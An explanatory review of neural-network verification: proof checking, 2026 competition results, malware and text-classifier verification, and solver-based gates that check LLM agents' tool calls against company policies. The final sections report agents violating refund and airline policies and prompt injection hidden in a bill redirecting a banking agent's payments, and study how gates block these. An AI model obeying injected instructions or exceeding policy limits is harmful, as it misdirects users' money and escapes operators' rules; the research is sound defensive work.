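Marabou can produce proofs of its unsat answers. This protects users against many bugs in Marabou, including undiscovered ones, because a false statement has no valid proof. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, the method is tied to one verifier, and most others do not produce proofs.

The checker could have bugs too, although it is much smaller than the solver. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, mention that other researchers used Imandra, a system for proving programs correct, to build a checker for Marabou's proofs. An analyst who uses this checker no longer has to trust Marabou's search, but must trust Imandra and the translation of the network into constraints. If the translation has left out a layer, the checker may approve a valid proof about a different network from the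 one the analyst meant to verify.

Davis and colleagues proved part of a verifier correct before running it. Their tool, VERAPAK, divides the input region into smaller boxes and passes each one to another verifier. If VERAPAK lost a box, it could declare a region safe without checking all of it. They modeled the division step in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and proved that the boxes always cover the region and that the process always stops. The proof holds even if the other verifier returns "unknown" every time, but it assumes that any definite answers from that verifier are correct.

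The Dafny model uses exact real numbers because proofs about floating-point numbers took too long. The working program is in Python and rounds numbers, so there might be a tiny gap between two neighbouring boxes. Davis and colleagues test the Python code with many generated inputs to look for such differences. Dafny also relies on Z3 to check its proofs, so a bug in Z3 could affect the result.

Verifiers that use exact arithmetic can be very slow. For the colour photograph network, the formally verified certifier that Murray tested needed tens of hours of preparation before it could check a single image. Murray's version does most of this work in double precision and tracks the largest possible error, which reduced the time to 19.5 seconds. Murray proved the mathematics of the method in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that implements it is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

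Engineers may also want to combine a proof about a network with a proof about the machine it controls. The tool Vehicle supports this by connecting neural network verifiers to proof assistants such as Isabelle. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) lists importing the verifiers' proofs as future work. Isabelle could then check the proof about the network instead of relying on the verifier's answer.

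## What has been verified, at what size and at what cost

The broadest evidence on how often verifiers reach an answer comes from VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues report that 13 tools entered the 2026 competition, which set 3,618 queries about 553 networks. Studies of particular security systems are much smaller, but they describe the attacker in more detail, which makes it easier to judge how useful a proof is.

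### The 2026 competition

The organisers sorted the queries into 30 benchmarks, each built around one task, such as recognising traffic signs or classifying malware. The average time limit per query ranged from 20 seconds on one benchmark to an hour on another. All tools ran on rented computers that cost the same, and ten of the 13 teams chose one with a graphics processor. A tool that used the full time limit on every query would have run for 147.5 hours.

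On each benchmark, the best tool scored 100 and the others scored in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 queries counted as much as one with 1,080. The table shows some results for the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries. "Undecided" includes queries that a tool did not attempt.

| Tool | Place | Score | Unsat | Sat | Incorrect | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
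| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 |
| vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 1,808 |

α,β-CROWN also solved all 245 queries in the smaller extended track, so it left just under 6% of the 3,618 undecided. That figure depends heavily on the mix of queries. Nearly a third of the regular track concerns small text classifiers with 30 inputs, and these account for 662 of α,β-CROWN's 1,182 sat answers.

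One of the organisers entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, for comparison. It runs an ordinary attack algorithm, then computes bounds, and gives up if these don't settle the query. It found 85% as many attacks as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so on these benchmarks the more elaborate search in the leading tools matters mostly for finding proofs.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University wrote vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines several known techniques with its own branch-and-bound solver. The organisers found no wrong answers from it, but they would usually miss a false proof from any tool if nobody had a counterexample.

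This weakness in the rules may have affected the scores. ACT, which came tenth, reported that it had proved all 200 queries about vision transformers, while no other tool proved more than α,β-CROWN's 123. ACT received full points, which lowered α,β-CROWN's score by 38.5 points because scores are relative to the best tool. But the benchmark can hardly expose a false proof, because its designers had removed nearly all the images with known attacks. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, and Marabou's perfect result on the same networks in 2023 turned out to rest on invalid proofs. ACT's proofs may be correct, but they need checking before anyone relies on them.

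On another benchmark, about adaptive cruise control, the organisers must have given full points for both sat and unsat on at least one query. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 queries and reported 16 as sat, while vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 sat answers. The organisers probably accepted both answers because, under the rules, a counterexample that narrowly misses the output condition earns points but cannot refute a proof.

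### How an SMT-style tool compares

NeuralSAT was the only entrant in 2026 whose developers described it as following the design of SMT solvers. In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) ranked it last of eight tools. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, came third that year and has not competed since. NeuralSAT rose to second of seven in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and fell to fourth of 13 in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of its code, so it probably fell because of stronger rivals, different queries and stricter rules.

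NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect answers lowered its score. If it had returned unknown for all 94 queries, it would have scored about 1,866, enough for third place. The text classifiers accounted for 86 of the incorrect answers, and SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden attacks, accounted for the other eight. They are not necessarily false proofs, because the organisers also count a sat answer as incorrect if its counterexample is missing or invalid. Another tool, Agate, had 955 incorrect results, and its developer attributes its poor performance partly to a bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

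On small and medium-sized ReLU networks, NeuralSAT did about as well as the best tools. It proved as many collision-avoidance properties as any other tool and solved 149 of the 150 malware queries. It fell behind on larger image classifiers, proving 100 queries on TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) against 139 for α,β-CROWN. The gap was wider on vision transformers, where it proved 63 and α,β-CROWN proved 123. It still had the third-highest number of proofs overall, ahead of PyRAT.

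No general-purpose SMT solver competed by itself, but Z3 had a minor part in SobolBox, which came 12th. SobolBox estimates a network's lowest and highest outputs by sampling and optimisation, then uses Z3 to check whether a failure is possible within that range. SobolBox's unsat answers are unsound, as its developer acknowledges, because the true range may be wider than the estimate.

### The collision-avoidance networks since 2017

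The 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 are still in the competition. The benchmark checks four properties on every network and six more on one network each, for 186 queries in all. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished.

The limit is now 116 seconds per query. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and vibecheck each solved all 186 queries, 139 of them unsat and 47 sat. Vibecheck took less than five seconds on most of them and 18.1 seconds on one. A query that took a full day in 2017 and now finishes within the limit runs at least 700 times faster. Graphics processors explain only part of this improvement, since nnenum ran without a graphics processor and still solved 183 queries, with one incorrect answer.

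These properties cover whole ranges of speeds, distances and angles, so a proof of one establishes more than a proof about tiny changes to a single input. Verifiers can handle such wide regions partly because there are only five inputs to divide up. Another benchmark goes further, checking controllers over their entire permitted range of states. Its networks have two to six inputs and a few thousand parameters, and the best tools solved all 12 queries, six sat and six unsat.

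A proof about ACAS Xu does not by itself rule out an attack on the aircraft's sensors, because advice that is correct for falsified readings may be wrong for the aircraft's true position. To rule out such an attack, the query would have to include both the true readings and the altered ones, as with the blood pressure monitor.

### Malware classifiers

The competition's main security benchmark, MalBeWare, consists of 150 queries about three malware classifiers, which have between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 inputs. The time limit averages 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved every query, finding 121 unsat and 29 sat.

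| Tool | Unsat | Sat | Incorrect | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 120 | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 120 | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 121 | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| NNV | 119 | 17 | 0 | 14 |
| nnenum | 79 | 8 | 2 | 61 |

SuperSimple missed only one query, so nearly all of them were easy for current methods. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about harder cases. The competition report also does not describe what changes the attacker may make.

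An earlier study, *Case Study* (Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024), verified classifiers that treat a program as a greyscale picture, with one pixel for each byte, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Its smallest image network connects the 4,096 pixels directly to 25 outputs, which takes 102,425 parameters. The networks in MalBeWare have the same number of inputs, and the smallest has the same number of parameters, so they probably classify program images too.

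The classifier in that study has one output for each of 25 malware families and none for harmless software. A sat answer therefore means that the attacker can make the classifier name the wrong family, which could mislead an investigator but would not get the file past a detector.

The attacker in these image queries could change every pixel by up to 1, 2 or 3 steps on a scale of 255. Robinette and colleagues tested five images from each family with two verifiers, NNV and nnenum. For the largest network, nnenum proved 90% of the images safe at one step and 64% at three, taking about 40 seconds per image. NNV averaged 710 seconds at three steps. Results differed widely between families. At two steps, NNV proved all five images safe in every network for some families, such as Skintrim.N, but proved no images safe for Autorun.K.

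They also verified networks that label a file harmless or malicious, which is closer to the small detector's task. These networks use 2,381 features per file, including byte counts, file size and hashed names, from a collection of 134,435 files. They have either no hidden layer, 4 hidden units or 16 hidden units, and all reach about 99% accuracy. For each of 100 randomly chosen files, the attacker could change certain features, each by a fixed percentage of its range. The table shows how many files nnenum proved safe.

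| Features the attacker may change | Largest change | No hidden layer | 4 hidden units | 16 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01% | 94 | 99 | 100 |
| All | 0.1% | 19 | 31 | 34 |
| Continuous and discrete only | 0.1% | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Discrete only | 1% | 68 | 90 | 92 |
| Continuous only | 10% | 56 | 81 | 82 |

Each check took about half a second on an ordinary computer. The remaining files are a mixture of sat and undecided, which Robinette and colleagues do not separate. For the network without a hidden layer, however, the bounds should be exact because there are no ReLUs, so the 81 files that nnenum could not prove safe at 0.1% almost certainly have real counterexamples, apart from any that the network already misclassified.

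These percentages need careful interpretation. Only about 43% of the files were malicious, so many of the proofs show that a harmless file is still classified as harmless. The size of the permitted change also varies widely between features. Robinette and colleagues give the example of a feature that ranges from 3 to 567, for which 0.1% is a change of 0.56. If that feature is a count, the attacker cannot change it at all, because a count changes by at least 1. But some discrete features run up to 4.3 billion, where 0.1% allows a change of about four million.

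Which features the attacker can change matters even more. Most of the proofs fail when every feature can change by 0.1%, but many of those changes are meaningless, such as a slight change to a feature that can only be 0 or 1. Restricting the attacker to continuous and discrete features gives almost perfect results. Neither case describes a real attacker, who might change a few features greatly by appending a large block of harmless data to a file.

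*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat model closer to this, in which the attacker appends harmless bytes or modifies sections of the file that do not run. *A Malware Detection Model as a Benchmark for Neural Network Verification* (2026) also supplies a detector and queries in the competition's formats.

Such a check takes half a second per file, so an operator could run it while the detector is in use. If the detector labels a new file harmless and the verifier proves that every file within the permitted range gets the same label, the new file cannot be a slightly altered version of one the detector would have flagged. If the proof fails, the operator could send the file for closer inspection. But if all features can change by 0.1%, about two thirds of files would fail the check even with the best network in the study.

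### Small changes to stored weights

Tumlin and colleagues also verified a digit classifier against changes to its stored weights. The network had five hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 units each. Any weight in one chosen layer could change by a small fraction of that layer's weight range, while the image stayed fixed.

Verifying altered weights is much easier for a fixed image than in general, because the inputs to the altered layer are then known and the constraints stay linear. With changes of up to 0.2% in one layer, the tool proved that 69 of 100 images would keep their labels, compared with 13 for an older method. The other 31 are undecided because the tool's bounds were too loose to show whether an attack exists.

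A change of 0.2% is about the size of the rounding error from storing weights in eight bits, so the result is useful for checking that compression is safe. The proofs do not cover an attacker who flips bits in memory, which could change a weight by far more.

### Where verification runs out of time

Certified training is a way of training a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. Even networks trained this way can take a lot of computing time to verify completely. For the 2026 competition, one of the organisers used certified training on six image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, and those alone used about 35 days of computing time.

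The published figures give each network's ordinary accuracy, the share of images proved safe and the share that timed out. The share successfully attacked can be calculated by subtraction. All figures in the table are percentages of the test images. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Images and perturbation bound | Network | Wrong without an attack | Attack exists | Undecided | Proved safe |
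|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 16.5 | 10.9 | 6.6 | 66.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 14.6 | 10.8 | 14.3 | 60.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 42.8 | 20.4 | 1.3 | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 42.3 | 21.8 | 1.3 | 34.6 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 58.8 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 27.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 58.1 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 28.4 |

Studies often report only the share proved safe, which can be misleading. In the top two rows, the wide network may be just as robust as the other one but harder to verify. Its share proved safe is almost six points lower, but it has many more undecided images, and the share of images with a known attack is nearly the same for both networks. The wide network also makes fewer ordinary mistakes.

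Making the networks provably robust also makes them less accurate. At a perturbation bound of 8/255, they misclassify more than 40% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, while ordinary networks classify well over 90% correctly.

The competition used 60 of these queries, chosen to be difficult. Of the ten queries for each network, three had timed out and three had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 (27 unsat and 11 sat), Vibecheck solved 33 and NeuralSAT solved 20. α,β-CROWN left 22 queries open, or 37% of this selection, compared with 5% of the original 60,000 checks.

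### Large networks and small regions

A large network is not always harder to verify than a small one. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on several benchmarks from 2026.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Unsat | Sat | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
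| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16 is by far the largest network here, and α,β-CROWN proved every query about it. But there were only 18 queries, and in some of them the attacker could change just one pixel. When the attacker can change so little, bounds fix most of the ReLUs as active or inactive and leave few cases to search.

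The traffic-sign networks are about a hundredth of the size, yet no tool proved any query about them. The attacker could change every pixel by between 1 and 15 steps. α,β-CROWN found attacks in 36 of the 45 cases and left nine undecided. This result is still useful to a security engineer because it shows that these networks fail under small changes.

The MetaRoom queries test whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera moves much further than that in normal use, so the 93 proofs cover only a tiny part of the camera movements that an attacker or an uneven floor could cause.

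Researchers can cover more realistic changes by placing a second network in front of the classifier. In one benchmark, a generative network turns a handwritten digit and a few control values into a slanted version of it. The verifier searches over the control values instead of the pixels. α,β-CROWN solved all 72 of these queries, 64 unsat and 8 sat. The proofs cover only images that the generative network can produce, which may not include every way a person could slant a digit.

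### How the choice of queries affects the results

Benchmark designers often leave out easy queries, because these do not help compare tools. For the vision transformers, they discarded images that a standard attack could defeat and images that a simple method could prove safe. For CIFAR-100, they discarded images that were easy to prove safe. Tools therefore probably solve a smaller share of queries on these benchmarks than they would on ordinary images.

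Other choices make the results look better. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Their designers also replaced one standard type of layer to make verification easier. In an object-detection benchmark, the designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. Neither result shows that a verifier could handle the full-sized version.

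Many developers also tune their tools for each benchmark. A company verifying its own network for the first time will not have tuned settings, so a tool that works without tuning, like NeuralSAT, may suit it better than one that scores a few points higher.

### Replaying attacks outside the solver

Competition organisers replay every counterexample on the network, but not on the system that would use the network. In 2025 they found that some counterexamples gave different outputs on different hardware, and they published two sets of results, one with a small tolerance and one without.

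A counterexample may also violate the specification without being a failure that matters. Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2025) criticise existing work for rarely checking whether a domain expert would consider a counterexample genuine. For example, changing an image until it looks like a different object is not an attack if the model labels the new object correctly.

For malware, the attacker also has to build a working file. Robinette and colleagues do not report trying to turn any counterexample back into a program. In the image networks, each pixel of the shrunken image combines many bytes, and changing those bytes at random would usually stop the program from running. In the feature networks, most of the 2,381 features come from hashes, which an attacker cannot set one at a time. A sat answer that changes all of them by 0.1% may describe a file that nobody can make. Confirming the attack would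 require writing the file, running it to check that it still does harm, and passing it through the complete detector, including its feature extraction code.

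## Language models and the agents built on them

Large language models are far too big for current verifiers, and a faster solver would fix only part of the problem. Researchers have instead verified small classifiers that screen text, or checked a language model's answers and actions against written rules without verifying the model itself.

### Why analysts do not encode the whole model

The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have about 70,000 parameters. Llama-3.3-70B, a language model that can run agents, has a million times as many, and the largest models with published weights have a trillion or more. Researchers have also verified small text transformers, using methods that may return "unknown". *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), which reviews this work, mentions guarantees for larger models such as BERT, with about 110 million parameters, and Alpaca,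 with 7 billion. These guarantees come from *randomised smoothing*, which runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes the most common label. They cover this voting procedure, not the model alone, and hold only with a stated probability.

Transformers also need harder arithmetic than ReLU networks. To work out how much one word matters to another, a transformer multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the text, then applies softmax to the results. Every layer therefore contains products of unknowns and exponentials. A verifier can put linear bounds on these steps, but the bounds tend to get looser with each layer. If the text can have any length, verification may be undecidable.

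A language model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A formula for a 500-token reply would therefore need about 500 linked copies of the network's calculations.

Even with unlimited computing power, the analyst would need a formula for the failure. "The reply contains this credit card number" is easy to write as a comparison of strings. Nobody has a formula for "the reply helps someone build a weapon", because that depends on what the words mean and what the reader already knows. The analyst could add a second network to classify the reply, but a proof would then rule out only the replies that this network classifies as harmful, and a sat answer might give a harmless reply that the network misclassifies.

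### Verifying a classifier that screens text

In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, each sentence becomes a point with 30 coordinates. The verifier checks whether a small classifier gives the same label to every point in a box. Casadio and colleagues studied this method on two tasks. The first is detecting when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, a question that some proposed laws would require a chatbot to answer honestly. The second is detecting medical questions, so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice.

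A separate transformer, Sentence-BERT, turns the sentences into numbers. The classifier has 128 hidden units and about 4,200 parameters, and labels about 94% of test sentences correctly. The classifier is easy to encode, but the proofs about it don't cover Sentence-BERT.

Hardly any point close to a sentence corresponds to another sentence, whereas every point close to an image is also an image. This is part of what Casadio and colleagues call the *embedding gap*. A proof about a box around a sentence covers infinitely many points, but the original may be the only sentence in the box. To measure the gap, they altered the sentences with changes such as typos, missing words and different word order, then counted how many of the results fell inside the boxes. They tried boxes with a fixed ε around each sentence, and boxes drawn around a sentence together with several altered versions of it.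 ERAN is an incomplete verifier, while Marabou is complete. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task | Box | Boxes proved by ERAN | Boxes proved by Marabou | Altered sentences inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a robot?" | ε = 0.005 | 88.7 | not reported | 1.95 |
| "Are you a robot?" | ε = 0.05 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 38.5 |
| "Are you a robot?" | around versions with changed words | 1.8 | 11.7 | 47.7 |
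| Medical questions | ε = 0.005 | 97.9 | not reported | 0.09 |
| Medical questions | ε = 0.05 | 5.0 | 38.0 | 28.5 |
| Medical questions | around rephrased versions | 50.1 | 61.6 | 28.7 |

For medical questions, the smallest boxes score almost perfectly on the usual measure, but they contain only 10 of the 11,209 altered sentences. Boxes drawn around altered versions score better on both measures than boxes with ε = 0.05. The figures in the last column are still higher than what the proofs cover, because they include sentences in boxes that the verifier could not prove. The altered sentences were also made with the same kinds of change used to shape the boxes, so a real user's wording may be more likely to fall outside them. Casadio and colleagues could prove more boxes after training the classifier to resist the worst points inside them.

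A box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. A language model prompted to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If the new sentence's point lies in the verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

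When only a few changes are possible, the analyst can avoid the gap by running the whole system on every changed sentence. A sentence of 30 letters has 30 · 25 = 750 versions with one wrong letter, and testing all of them covers Sentence-BERT as well as the classifier. The same sentence has about 1.4 trillion versions with five wrong letters, which is too many to test.

### Checking an action against a written rule

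An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a program that issues refunds. An analyst can leave the model unverified and place a check, or gate, between the model and its tools. Suppose a shop allows refunds only within 30 days of purchase and up to $200, and the agent proposes to refund $150 for something bought 12 days ago:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const days Real)
(declare-const amount Real)
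(declare-const allowed Bool)

; the rule
(assert (= allowed (and (<= days 30) (<= amount 200))))

; the proposed tool call
(assert (= days 12))
(assert (= amount 150))
(assert allowed)
```

The query describes a permitted action instead of an attack, so sat means the refund can go ahead. If the customer bought the item 45 days ago, the solver returns unsat and the gate blocks the call.

The solver has proved only that the first call meets this formula and the second does not. This doesn't show that the purchase date is right or that the formula matches what the shop meant. For example, the shop may have meant to limit refunds to $200 per order, but the formula allows two refunds of $150 on the same order.

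In this version of the query, a missing fact can let through a call that breaks the rule. If the program leaves out the line for `days`, the solver can choose a value such as 10 and return sat. The analyst can prevent this by asserting `(not allowed)` instead and having the gate let the call through only if the answer is unsat. A sat answer then means that the call might break the rule. When all the facts are present, both versions lead to the same decision.

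When all the facts are present, an ordinary program can evaluate the rule without a solver. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) compiles company policies into such programs, which run before each tool call. Engineers can also verify this kind of code with established methods. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Those proofs are about ordinary software, not the weights of a language model.

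A solver is more useful when some values are still unknown. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's whole plan before any tool runs. Suppose the plan is to look up an order and refund the full price if the purchase is at most 30 days old. The solver looks for an order that would make this plan break the shop's rule and finds one with a price of $250, so the system can reject the plan. If the plan also required the price to be at most $200, the solver would return unsat, meaning that the plan obeys the formula for every order.

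### Errors in translating prose to logic

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into a form a solver can read. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) tested four ways of translating a 1,242-word airline policy from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. Asking a language model for SMT-LIB produced code with syntax errors and undefined symbols. Sending Z3's error messages back to the model fixed the syntax, but the 50 to 60 lines it produced left out many essential rules.

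Amazon's Automated Reasoning tool produced about 600 lines that covered about 95% of the policy, as judged by a language model. But many rules were too loose. One allowed customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking but did not prohibit cancelling later. It was a one-way implication, like the heart-alarm rule in the health monitor. The same mistake in the shop's rule would let the gate allow a refund for a purchase made 45 days ago. In the end, Winston and colleagues combined the Amazon tool with special instructions and manual corrections.

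Translations can also be too strict. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to extract candidate rules from τ²-bench policies and found structural defects in 29 of 79 airline rules and 7 of 53 retail rules. One rule blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that performed the login. They could find such defects without a solver, by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments.

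These comparisons miss rules that work but have the wrong meaning. A telephone company's policy said to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The extracted rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

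A solver can help check a translation. *MANTRA* (2026) uses Z3 to compare two formal readings of the same manual and find a sequence of tool calls on which they conflict. This comparison will not reveal a mistake that both readings share. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) discards translations that contradict themselves or leave the answer ambiguous, but acknowledges that the remaining ones may still have the wrong meaning. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a specification and then a checking program, with a proof that the program matches the specification. A person still has to confirm that the specification matches the policy.

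### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon offers Automated Reasoning checks as a service for chatbots that answer questions about a company's rules. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works. Language models translate the policy into SMT-LIB once, and experts can then correct the result. For each chatbot answer, language models translate the known facts and the claim. If the facts are consistent with the policy, the solver checks whether the claim could be false and whether it could be true:

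- If the claim cannot be false, it follows from the policy and the service reports it as valid.
- If the claim cannot be true, the service reports it as invalid.
- If both are possible, the service reports that the policy and the known facts do not settle the question.

In one example, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. People over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A chatbot tells a visitor over 65 that $35.40 is not enough in the low season. This is correct if the visitor pays only in cash, since the price is (0.6 · 37.50 + 10) · 1.1 = $35.75. But visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents each, and each credit covers a dollar of the price before tax. Using credits limits the discount to 25%, which raises the price before tax to $38.125. With 15 credits, the visitor pays $9 for the credits and $23.125 in cash, or $35.34 including tax,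 so $35.40 is enough. The solver found a way to pay using credits, so it did not approve the chatbot's answer. When two language models judged the answer directly, both labeled it valid.

An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness", by which they mean the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. A service that never approved anything would therefore score 100%. In their test of 1,689 decisions, the service approved 179 answers, and 10 of those (5.6%) were wrong. It approved only 14.9% of the answers it should have approved.

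The service reached these figures by having language models translate each answer three times and approving it only if all three translations agreed. With one translation, 7.8% of approvals were wrong and the service approved 28.0% of the correct answers. Requiring agreement therefore prevented some errors but almost halved the number of correct answers approved.

Nobody had corrected the policy translations in this test. In a smaller study of an airline's refund policy, a person spent several hours correcting the translation. Before the corrections, 2 of 13 approvals were wrong; afterwards, none of 20 were. The service also approved more of the correct answers, 45.5% compared with 25% before. These results are encouraging, but only about a third of the test cases had been kept out of the correction process. The sample was also small. If one in ten of the service's approvals were wrong on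 average, it would still make no mistakes in 20 approvals about 12% of the time.

The corrections dealt with real problems in the policy. It denied refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later passage made an exception for anyone denied boarding. The translation turned these into two contradictory rules, and the solver detected the conflict when someone asked about being denied boarding. Another passage offered refunds for delays of at least five hours but didn't make clear whether passengers who still travelled could claim one, which only the airline could decide.

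### Results with working agents

Winston and colleagues tested their final translation on 50 airline tasks, running each one four times. With the solver, the share of the agent's data-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct calls. Overall task success improved slightly. The team had used the same benchmark to find and repair loose rules, so the results might be worse on a new policy.

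The solver may have evaluated its formula correctly every time and still let invalid calls through. A language model extracted the facts from the conversation, and it could have extracted a date or a booking incorrectly. Some invalid calls may have complied with the policy but been wrong for the task. The published results do not separate these causes.

The gate built by Yu and colleagues takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, and ignores the agent's claims. On the airline tasks, it reduced policy violations from 234 of 353 data-changing calls to 3 of 116, while the number of compliant calls fell only from 119 to 113. On the retail tasks, it reduced violations from 188 of 611 calls to 40 of 582. Without the gate, the agent broke the airline policy in 66.3% of calls, or 36.8% under a more permissive reading of the rule about asking customers for confirmation.

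They also tested the gate against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a bill. Without a gate, 46.5% of attacks on a banking agent succeeded. The gate allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before, and none of 288 attacks sent money to the attacker. In eight cases the agent still made the injected payment to someone the user had paid before, which the policy permits. The gate also refused a legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

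Such rules hinder some kinds of work more than others. On the banking tasks without an attack, success fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, but with only 16 tasks, the difference could be due to chance. For an agent using the messaging program Slack, making one rule stricter reduced the number of attacks carried out from 15 of 105 to none. It also cut success on ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the agent often had to act on names or addresses it had found in messages.
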